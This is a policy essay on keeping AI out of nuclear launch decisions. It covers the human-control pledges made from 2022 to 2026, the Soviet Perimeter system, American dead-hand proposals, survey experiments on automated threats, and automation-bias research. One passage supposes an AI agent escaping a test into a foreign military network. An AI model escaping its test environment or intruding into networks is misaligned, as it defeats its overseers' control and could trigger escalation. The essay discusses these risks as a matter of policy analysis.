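The American wording began as a minor addition to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy. McGuire recalled suggesting in mid-2021, when he was at the White House, that the United States should say it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. Defence Department officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do such a thing. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because those officials had more important things to argue about.

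Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that many nuclear specialists had felt the same way. They were already dealing with delayed weapons programmes and growing foreign arsenals, and they didn't see what AI changed. The drafters put their sentence in a paragraph about unintended escalation, such as the accidental use of a weapon, and made it broader than the rule McGuire now defends.

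Vaddi remembered the review as the first such policy among the five nuclear-weapon states, with Britain and France following later that year. But Britain was the first to commit publicly, in a strategy published in June 2022. The joint paper is dated 29 July, and the Biden administration released the review in October. Work on the review had begun earlier, so the idea may still have come from the United States.

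The next step was to persuade other countries. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the State Department proposed a political declaration with 12 measures. One measure repeated the sentence from the joint paper almost word for word, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported. More than 50 states, including the United States, China, France and Britain, endorsed a separate and much more general "call to action". They agreed that humans should remain "responsible and accountable" when armed forces use AI, and warned that adopting it too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

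The State Department dropped the nuclear measure from the American declaration when it issued a revised version in November 2023. That version does not mention nuclear weapons, so states made no nuclear promise by endorsing it. The sentence returned in 2024, when the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome document of the REAIM summit in South Korea, called human control over these steps "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. The Arms Control Association does not list China, India or Russia among the endorsers.

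The Biden administration also approached China directly. Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised talks on the dangers of AI. A large American delegation went to Switzerland for those talks in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The Chinese officials soon turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

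A few months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi said the United States had worked for a couple of years to get China to make a statement like its own, and he called the result much simpler and less expansive. It omitted the words about informing and executing. Neither he nor Sullivan explained why China accepted this sentence after rejecting so much in Switzerland. One plausible reason is that it didn't require China to give up anything it was known to want. It also required no inspections and revealed nothing about Chinese forces.

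The two sides agreed only to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Press reports have sometimes overstated this. The Los Angeles Times wrote that they had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be close to a full ban.

The participants still valued it. McGuire pointed out that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy, and Vaddi considered it a win that the two governments' accounts of a meeting contained the same sentence. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could do something together on AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but said it did not seem particularly interested.

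### What happened to the promises in 2026

For a time it was unclear whether the Trump administration stood by the American promise. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan a new nuclear posture review. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, he considered the 2018 review from Trump's first term sufficient. The promise to keep a human in the loop appeared in the Biden administration's review, so returning to the 2018 review could have meant dropping the promise.

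The administration answered the question in May, in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference. It promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The new sentence leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to". It could be read to cover every step that informs a president, or to require only a person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association says the sentence reaffirms the old policy, which is probably what the administration intended.

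In these voluntary national reports, governments describe what they are doing under the treaty. *Messages from Moscow*, a spring newsletter article from Strategic Simplicity, noted that Russia and Britain had submitted their reports that year and France the year before, but that China and the United States had not yet submitted theirs. The United States later told the conference that it had released a report and held a side event to discuss it. France's report referred to the 2022 joint commitment, and Russia's contained the sentence about a "decisive role" for human judgement.

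The treaty's review conference could have turned these separate statements into a common one. In 2022 the three Western governments offered their sentence as one that all treaty members might endorse. But the 2022 conference ended without an agreed document, and so did the 2026 one (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*). Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, who presided over the 2026 conference, said the failure was "not surprising".

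The five nuclear-weapon states also have their own forum, the P5 process, which would be an obvious place to agree on what human control requires. In *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, Liang and Flatoff (2026) saw no signs of progress there before the conference. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired that February. The Trump administration wanted a replacement that included more countries, but little diplomacy had followed. In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to implement or enforce the human-control principle.

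There was more agreement at the Geneva talks on military AI, where many participants stressed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The participants discussed options ranging from exchanging information to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, but reached no consensus beyond broad agreement to keep talking.

### Whether the US–China dialogue covers nuclear command

The Trump administration regained interest in talking to China about AI in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so effective at breaking into computer systems that Anthropic withheld it from public release. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent particularly wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors".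 This was a different concern from the one behind the 2024 sentence.

The two presidents met again in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

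Neither government's published description of the September meeting lists nuclear command as a topic. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both. The American description refers to the "risks and benefits" of SI. The Chinese one includes the line "AI must be kept under human control", which resembles the 2024 sentence but does not mention nuclear weapons. Because the dialogue has no means of enforcement or verification, the article classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that shows others what a state is doing.

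Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The account of his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, does not mention nuclear command.

The incident channel could still matter for nuclear weapons. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese military network, Chinese officers might take it for the start of an attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent a disaster. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, word of it should quickly reach both leaders. The two governments have not announced such a rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant on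 Chinese technology policy, thought they would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

None of the promises made since 2022 would prevent an incident like this, because they concern a state's control over its own weapons. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted explicit bans on AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems and on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Their ideas came from a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that helps inform official talks, but neither government had endorsed them, according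 to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

McGuire doubted that the official talks would go much further soon. He told a panel discussion that the limited results of the September summit might already be near the most the two countries could achieve, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

### The Shenzhen meetings

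Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He summarised this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

A nuclear launch is a major military operation, so the understanding would cover it. But Bessent's wording sets a weaker standard than the one Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. For example, an officer who switched on an automatic retaliation system before a war would be "involved" in any launch it later made, but would not control the decision to fire. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, though, so his exact wording may not be significant.

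VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks, so there is no written version to compare with Bessent's words. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also mentioned a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but he treated this as a separate subject in the interview, as reported in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

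Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way summit the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, and none mentions AI. In the last one, the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue could cover human control over launch decisions, since all three governments already claim to support such control in some form. But the presidents set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on limiting their arsenals. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would stay in contact. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would have to comply with it.

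## The case against a ban

Seven governments already claim or endorse some form of human control over nuclear weapons, so critics can reasonably ask what a treaty would add. Some think a ban is unnecessary because no leader would let a machine decide, which is mainly an objection to the launch-only rule. Others think the full ban would give up useful technology, or that diplomats could reduce more risk by working on something else. The US government also opposes global governance of AI in general, but that is a political obstacle and has little to do with nuclear safety.

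### Whether a leader would hand over the decision

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues mainly from the character of politicians. Using nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach high office seldom doubt their own judgement. An elected leader who proposed to let a machine decide would face a public outcry and probably lose office. An authoritarian leader has even less reason to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. If this is right, Biden and Xi agreed so easily in 2024 to keep the decision under human control because neither had considered giving it to a machine.

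The article adds that armed forces have little military reason to automate nuclear decisions. They want AI for conventional wars, where targets move. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long in advance, so AI has less to speed up. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But the study covered published requests, and a secret programme might not appear among them.

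Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took the same view after Australia's foreign minister warned the UN Security Council about AI and nuclear weapons. He wrote in a post that "no state is ever going to give independent launch authority" to an AI, as Greene reports in *Penny Wong warns AI-powered nuclear weapons could ‘challenge the future of humanity’*.

This argument is good when the leader is alive, informed and in contact with the armed forces, but much weaker when the leader expects to die in a first strike. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

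### How Perimeter worked

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter in the 1970s, and most public knowledge of it comes from people who built or operated it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) is based on interviews with them, and American officials corroborated key details.

According to Blair, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would switch the system on in a crisis by sending a radio bunker near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. Instruments at the bunker would then monitor communications with the General Staff and check for signs of nuclear explosions nearby. If communications failed and the instruments detected explosions, the equipment would compose a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.

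Those rockets carried radio transmitters. During a flight of about 30 minutes over the Soviet missile fields, they would send firing signals directly to the nuclear missiles below, which could launch without any action by their crews. The Soviet military tested this on 13 November 1984, when a rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

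Accounts of Perimeter differ on how much people had to do. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article for Wired gave people a larger role. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of the article, Perimeter would bypass the chain of command and leave retaliation to one person in a hidden bunker with a launch button. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) also describes a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level official.

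Thompson's version would keep a human in the loop, but that person would be cut off from the leadership and might know little beyond the sensor data. In Blair's version, the team might have been able to prevent a launch by refusing to carry out its procedures, though he did not explain what the procedures were.

Either version is a problem for the claim that authoritarian leaders would never automate. American presidents prepared for their own deaths by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders built a machine instead, because sharing such authority was "anathema" in a centralised political system (Blair, 2014). Their unwillingness to share power pushed them towards automation, whereas AI Frontiers predicts that it will keep leaders away from it. A ruler who trusts nobody may see a machine that follows his instructions after his death as a way to keep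 control.

Not every leader wants responsibility for nuclear decisions. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a Soviet general recalls that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when his officers asked him to push a button in a 1972 exercise, and that he asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, presented relief from that burden as an advantage. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he says in an extract from Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

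Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources also said that Perimeter was meant to make war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their explanation that it would stop Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who knew retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning. This is a serious argument. Perimeter looked for actual nuclear explosions, according to Blair and Thompson, so sunlight on clouds, which caused the 1983 false alarm, could not have set it off. But Blair says the Soviet Union also adopted launch on warning, so Perimeter did not remove the danger it was supposedly meant to reduce.

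Russia probably still has some form of Perimeter. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty". Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* reports that Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, later said Russia had modernised it. Russian officers have an interest in making foreigners believe this, so their statements are not strong evidence of what Perimeter can do today. Schwartz and Horowitz class the Soviet version as rule-based software. That version shows that a government was willing to automate most of a nuclear launch, but not that any government would trust a neural network with one.

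### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin made a more ambitious proposal. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could fly low and avoid radar, and might destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

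Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose from the responses the president had approved, and direct American forces to carry it out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described this as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on this system, and also discussed making American forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking first on the basis of intelligence, and placing missiles near Russia and China so that their leaders would face the same time pressure.

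Five years later, their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* took a firmer position. It proposed that a new president go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to one of those choices and itself authorise the response. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch.

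To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and people would intervene if the algorithms disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin say their design "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority", because the president has already made the decision. That is true of the choice of response, but in automatic mode the software would still decide whether an attack was happening, as officers had to in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

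Their system would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one important way, because it would act on a warning before anything had exploded. Different algorithms would help only if they made different mistakes. Several programs reading the test data behind the 1979 alarm could all have reported a massive Soviet attack.

A rebuttal in War on the Rocks called an autonomous command system "a recipe for disaster" and argued that Lowther and McGiffin had misjudged both the threat and the technology. The United States also has missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so deterrence doesn't depend on responding within six minutes. The American government has not adopted the proposal and still promises to keep a human in the loop. But the proposal shows that informed people can favour automation as a way to make sure the president's decision takes effect, without wanting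 to take that decision away from him.

### A motive to automate, or to pretend

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a government might also automate the launch decision to win a confrontation. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to make convincing, because anyone who carried it out could expect retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that swerving is the only way to avoid a crash. A leader who handed the launch decision to a machine would similarly be giving up the ability to back down.

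Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect that NATO has launched a missile or deployed strike aircraft.

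The first experiment had 800 participants from the general public, and about 400 read each version, according to an earlier draft of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from those about the ordinary one.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would fire if NATO defied the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived chance of accidental use |
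|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

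The public consistently found the automated threat easier to believe. But in the first experiment, between 42% and 47% still supported defying Putin, whichever threat they read about. The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them less willing to defy Russia without making them think it was more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to a machine. Their commentary on the study, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), says that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, which overstates what they found among MPs.

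The study has other limits. It covered one country and one imagined crisis, and people answering a survey are not under attack. The first experiment told people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect. Because they had only 117 MPs, they showed each one both versions, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose.

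These results suggest a motive but are not enough to predict that any government would act on it. They also suggest that a government might gain something by falsely claiming to have switched on an automatic system, since a threat depends on what the other side believes. The experiments did not test such a bluff, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

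At least one Russian politician has tried to frighten an opponent with Perimeter. DW (2025) reported that in summer 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, told Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, Lavikainen (2025) considered this a surprisingly strong signal that would help to deter Russian threats. Medvedev was posting on social media and made no specific demand, so the episode is weak evidence of how a president would react in a real crisis.

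The claim that a launch-only rule is unnecessary is therefore overstated. One government has already automated much of its retaliation, and others might see an advantage in doing so. A rule might not stop them, because a leader willing to invade a neighbour might well break it, and outsiders would struggle to check his software. But a threat of automated retaliation deters only if the leader announces it, and under a rule he would then be openly admitting that he had broken his word. That would give other governments a clear reason to respond together.

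### What a full ban would give up

A full ban would rule out AI tools for early warning, data analysis and network security that could make nuclear weapons safer. Vincent Boulanin, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, expects machine learning to improve detection, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources and protect command systems from cyberattack.

A better warning system would be less likely to report an attack that isn't happening or to miss a real one. Rule-based software that looks for a ballistic path might do badly against a weapon that manoeuvres in flight, and a learned system could plausibly recognise it sooner. A government that used AI this way would be trying to prevent the same kind of false alarm that worries supporters of a ban.

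The best reply is that the danger depends on both how many false alarms a system produces and how often officers believe them. Suppose, for illustration, that an old system produces ten serious false alarms over some period and officers wrongly accept 1 in 100. The expected number of accepted false alarms is 0.1. A better system might produce only five, but if officers trusted it more and accepted 1 in 20, the expected number would rise to 0.25. Nobody knows the real figures, so neither side can show that AI would make warning safer or more dangerous overall.

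People might also trust the software too little. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on AI and security, who thinks officials could doubt the output of opaque systems during an emergency. Leaders might then spend the minutes AI saved them arguing about whether to believe its output.

The benefits would also differ between countries. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that faster processing helps less against an enemy with a small arsenal, because there is less data to sort. The United States, which has to track Russian forces, would gain more than a country whose only nuclear-armed rival has a few dozen missiles.

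Cyber defence is the most persuasive example in the case against a ban. AI tools can search software for security flaws, and an engineer can confirm a flaw before changing anything. Attackers with a model like Anthropic's Mythos would use it to find flaws regardless of the rules. If a government could not use similar tools on its own command network, a foreign intelligence service might find the flaws first.

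A full ban might still allow engineers to use AI to scan a copy of the software outside NC3 before installing it, but it would rule out AI that monitors the live network for intruders. That would be a real loss, although a monitoring tool that could block suspicious traffic could also block a genuine order from the president.

Some of the other promised benefits don't need AI. Lowther and McGiffin complain that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision in a real attack. Their manual mode would show the president what he had chosen in calmer conditions. But he could get most of that benefit by taking part in the exercises and keeping a written record of his choices.

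The claim that armed forces don't want AI in nuclear operations is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a ban would deprive them of something valuable. An AI Frontiers article says that militaries don't feel pressure to adopt AI for nuclear warfighting. If the same is true of the rest of NC3, they would lose little from a full ban. But Admiral Correll told Congress that AI was already "integral" to the mission of US Strategic Command. If he is right, militaries would lose more from a ban, but AI is also closer to nuclear decisions than the article suggests.

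Losing these benefits is a strong objection to a full ban, but a weaker objection to a ban only on AI that assesses attacks or recommends nuclear strikes, because there is little evidence that AI would do these tasks better than existing software.

### Other ways to reduce the risk

Even a well-designed ban might be a poor use of diplomats' time if other measures would make people safer. An AI Frontiers article calls attempts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic" and favours limiting hypersonic weapons instead, mainly boost-glide weapons, which rise on a rocket and then manoeuvre towards the target. These are not much faster than ballistic missiles, but they can avoid sensors until late in the flight, which the article estimates could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Lowther and McGiffin worry about the same loss of time, but they propose automating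 the response.

Taking weapons off alert would deal with the problem more directly. A government could store its warheads away from its missiles, so that crews would need hours or days to prepare a launch. If a neural network then mistook a reflection for an attack, nobody could fire before the mistake became obvious. The same delay would protect against a faulty chip, a hacker or a panicking president. In 1993 Blair called for this and for an end to the arrangements that let American commanders launch without the president.

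Governments have good reasons for not removing warheads from their missiles. Missiles without warheads are easier to destroy in a surprise attack. In a crisis, each side might also rush to refit its warheads before the other did, which could look like preparation for war. Submarines and mobile missiles would reduce the problem because an enemy can't easily find them. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that the United States could rely on such forces and respond only after a first strike, but they add that it would have to change its modernisation plans radically and accept that many Americans would die before it acted.

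States would give up less by improving communication than by accepting a ban. Writing for the European Leadership Network, Gryazin recommends testing hotlines regularly, creating them where none exist and using them for incidents that involve AI. He also wants governments to give notice of exercises with autonomous systems, so that nobody mistakes one for an attack. One model is the Vienna Document, an agreement under which European and North American states, including Russia, exchange military information and announce major exercises. Ryabikhin, writing about Russian nuclear command, thinks the lack of contact between the American and Russian militaries makes technical failures and human errors more dangerous.

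A hotline is of limited use during a false alarm, because a government that had launched an attack would also deny it. A hotline is more useful for explaining an accident or a suspicious exercise before the other side reacts.

Gryazin thinks governments should start on these measures now because negotiating a treaty will take years, but he does not see them as a reason to abandon one. He thinks the habits they create could support a later agreement. Most of the measures are also compatible with a ban. For example, a government can test its hotline to Moscow and also promise to keep AI out of launch decisions.

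Critics are probably right that taking weapons off alert would reduce more risk than a rule about AI. But Blair proposed this more than thirty years ago, and Russia and the United States still keep missiles ready to launch. Limits on hypersonic weapons face a similar problem, because the major powers have announced no talks on limiting their arsenals. A stronger measure does no good if governments keep refusing it, so a weaker rule they might accept could still be worth pursuing.

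Whether to prioritize an AI ban also depends on the country. If American, Chinese and Russian officials can negotiate on only a few subjects, they should probably spend more effort on alert levels and hotlines than on the wording of a ban. A country without nuclear weapons can press the nuclear-armed states to take theirs off alert, and it can also propose a rule on AI at the United Nations. Proposing a rule would not stop those states from working on alert levels and hotlines.

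## Does a human final decision remove the danger?

Supporters of a rule covering only the launch order and supporters of broader bans agree that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much protection that provides if AI has prepared all the information that person sees. AI could safely do this earlier work if a president could reliably spot its mistakes in a few minutes. Otherwise, the narrower rule would leave much of the danger in place.

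### Informing a decision and making one

A launch-only rule reserves the decision for a person but lets software inform it by supplying what the choice depends on. In a nuclear alert, that is mainly the evidence of an attack, the list of possible responses and the time left to pick one.

Suppose software merges satellite, radar and intelligence data and shows the president a 95% probability of attack. A radar operator in Alaska may doubt one of the readings, but the president sees only the combined figure. He can reject it, but he has no independent information to check it against.

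Software can narrow the president's options in the same way. Planners may have prepared dozens of responses, but the screen might show only the three the software ranks highest, all of them nuclear strikes. A president who picks the smallest has made a choice, but the screen didn't show him the option of waiting for better evidence. It might also count down to when warheads would hit American missile silos. That countdown depends on an estimate of where the warheads will land, and if the estimate is wrong, the president hurries for no reason.

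Whether software merely informs a decision therefore depends on how often the leader would reject its advice when it was wrong. Following good advice is fine, but a leader who also followed nearly all of the bad advice would have lost most of the control over the decision, even while keeping the formal authority to make it.

Human advisers have always had this kind of influence, but a president can question them and ask for a second opinion from someone who worked independently. Both are harder with an opaque neural network. If the same model produces the warning display, the intelligence summary and the list of options, all three could contain the same error and appear to confirm one another.

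The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that only humans authorise nuclear use, but it also expected AI to take over some of the steps before that decision. Kimball quotes its prediction that AI would automate some of the "intermediate stages" between detecting a target and firing at it.

This is already happening in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets. With Maven, a unit of 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Fewer people probably also see the data on its way to the commander, so fewer could notice a mistake.

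An operator's presence does not guarantee that anyone will catch an error. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people, even though, as Messmer points out, human operators were in the loop. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame a series of machine and human failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The operators' organisation also routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

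The case of Lavender, an Israeli program that searches databases of suspected combatants, is less clear. Messmer cites reports that operators had too little time to verify its output. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's results reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, people were in control and chose to tolerate the errors, and no rule about a human final decision would solve that problem.

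### How much an alarm should count

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong almost every time it reports an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one check in 100,000 coincides with a real attack, and that the system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks when there is no attack.

In 100,000 checks, there will be one attack, which the system will almost certainly detect. The other 99,999 checks will produce about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

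0.999 / (0.999 + 99.999) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

The manufacturer could truthfully call this system 99.9% accurate, but an officer would be badly mistaken to conclude that an alarm was 99.9% likely to be real, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms. No warning system has yet faced a real nuclear attack, so one in 100,000 may be too high.

A second sensor is one of two things that can raise the 1% chance that the attack is real. If another system with the same error rates also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance rises to about 91%. This is the point of the American two-sensor rule. But if one AI program processes both sets of readings and misinterprets them in the same way, the chance stays at 1%.

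If a crisis makes war so likely that one check in 1,000 coincides with an attack, a single alarm has about a 50% chance of being real. A leader who hears the alarm therefore has to judge how likely an attack was before it sounded, based partly on intelligence reports. A language model's error in one of those reports could make the leader far more willing to believe a false alarm, even if the warning system itself used no AI.

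Suppose that ten false alarms reach a leader over several decades. If he has a 99.9% chance of overriding each one, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If a small loss of scepticism lowers his reliability to 99%, the chance of a mistaken launch rises about tenfold, to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

That loss would be hard to notice in advance. A leader who is 99% reliable would have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through 100 drills without a mistake.

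The calculation assumes that each alarm is a separate test and that only one person can stop a launch. In practice, officers would check the alarm before it reached the president, which should make a wrong launch less likely. Their checks would help less if they all trusted the same display.

Even the less reliable leader is much better than none. A machine that fired at every alarm would start a war at the first false one, while this leader has about a 90% chance of getting through all ten false alarms without launching. The launch-only rule would therefore prevent the worst outcome, but whether it would be enough depends on how much AI reduces people's scepticism.

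### Experiments on automation bias

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Researchers have begun to measure both in military tasks.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of partly or entirely obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in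 testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the advice's influence because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with a participant's first answer. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have contradicted the first answer about half the time, so participants probably changed their answers in almost half of those cases.

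Experience with AI mattered, but more experience did not always mean more caution. The table shows the estimated chance that participants would change their answer after advice from an algorithm.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

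Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got all five practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Changing an answer can be sensible, however. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who might know more. They were also slightly more likely to follow a well-tested human analyst than a well-tested algorithm. The experiment shows that people under time pressure defer to advice, but it gives little reason to think they defer more to machines than to people. A president might be just as quick to accept a false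 alarm from a trusted general.

Soldiers may do better than the public. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets showed less automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think military training and teaching about AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it.

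Other explanations are possible. The two groups took part about two years apart, and in that time many people learned from chatbots that AI makes mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. The finding is still encouraging for military staff, who can train for years with the systems they use, but it is less relevant to presidents, who rarely take part in nuclear exercises.

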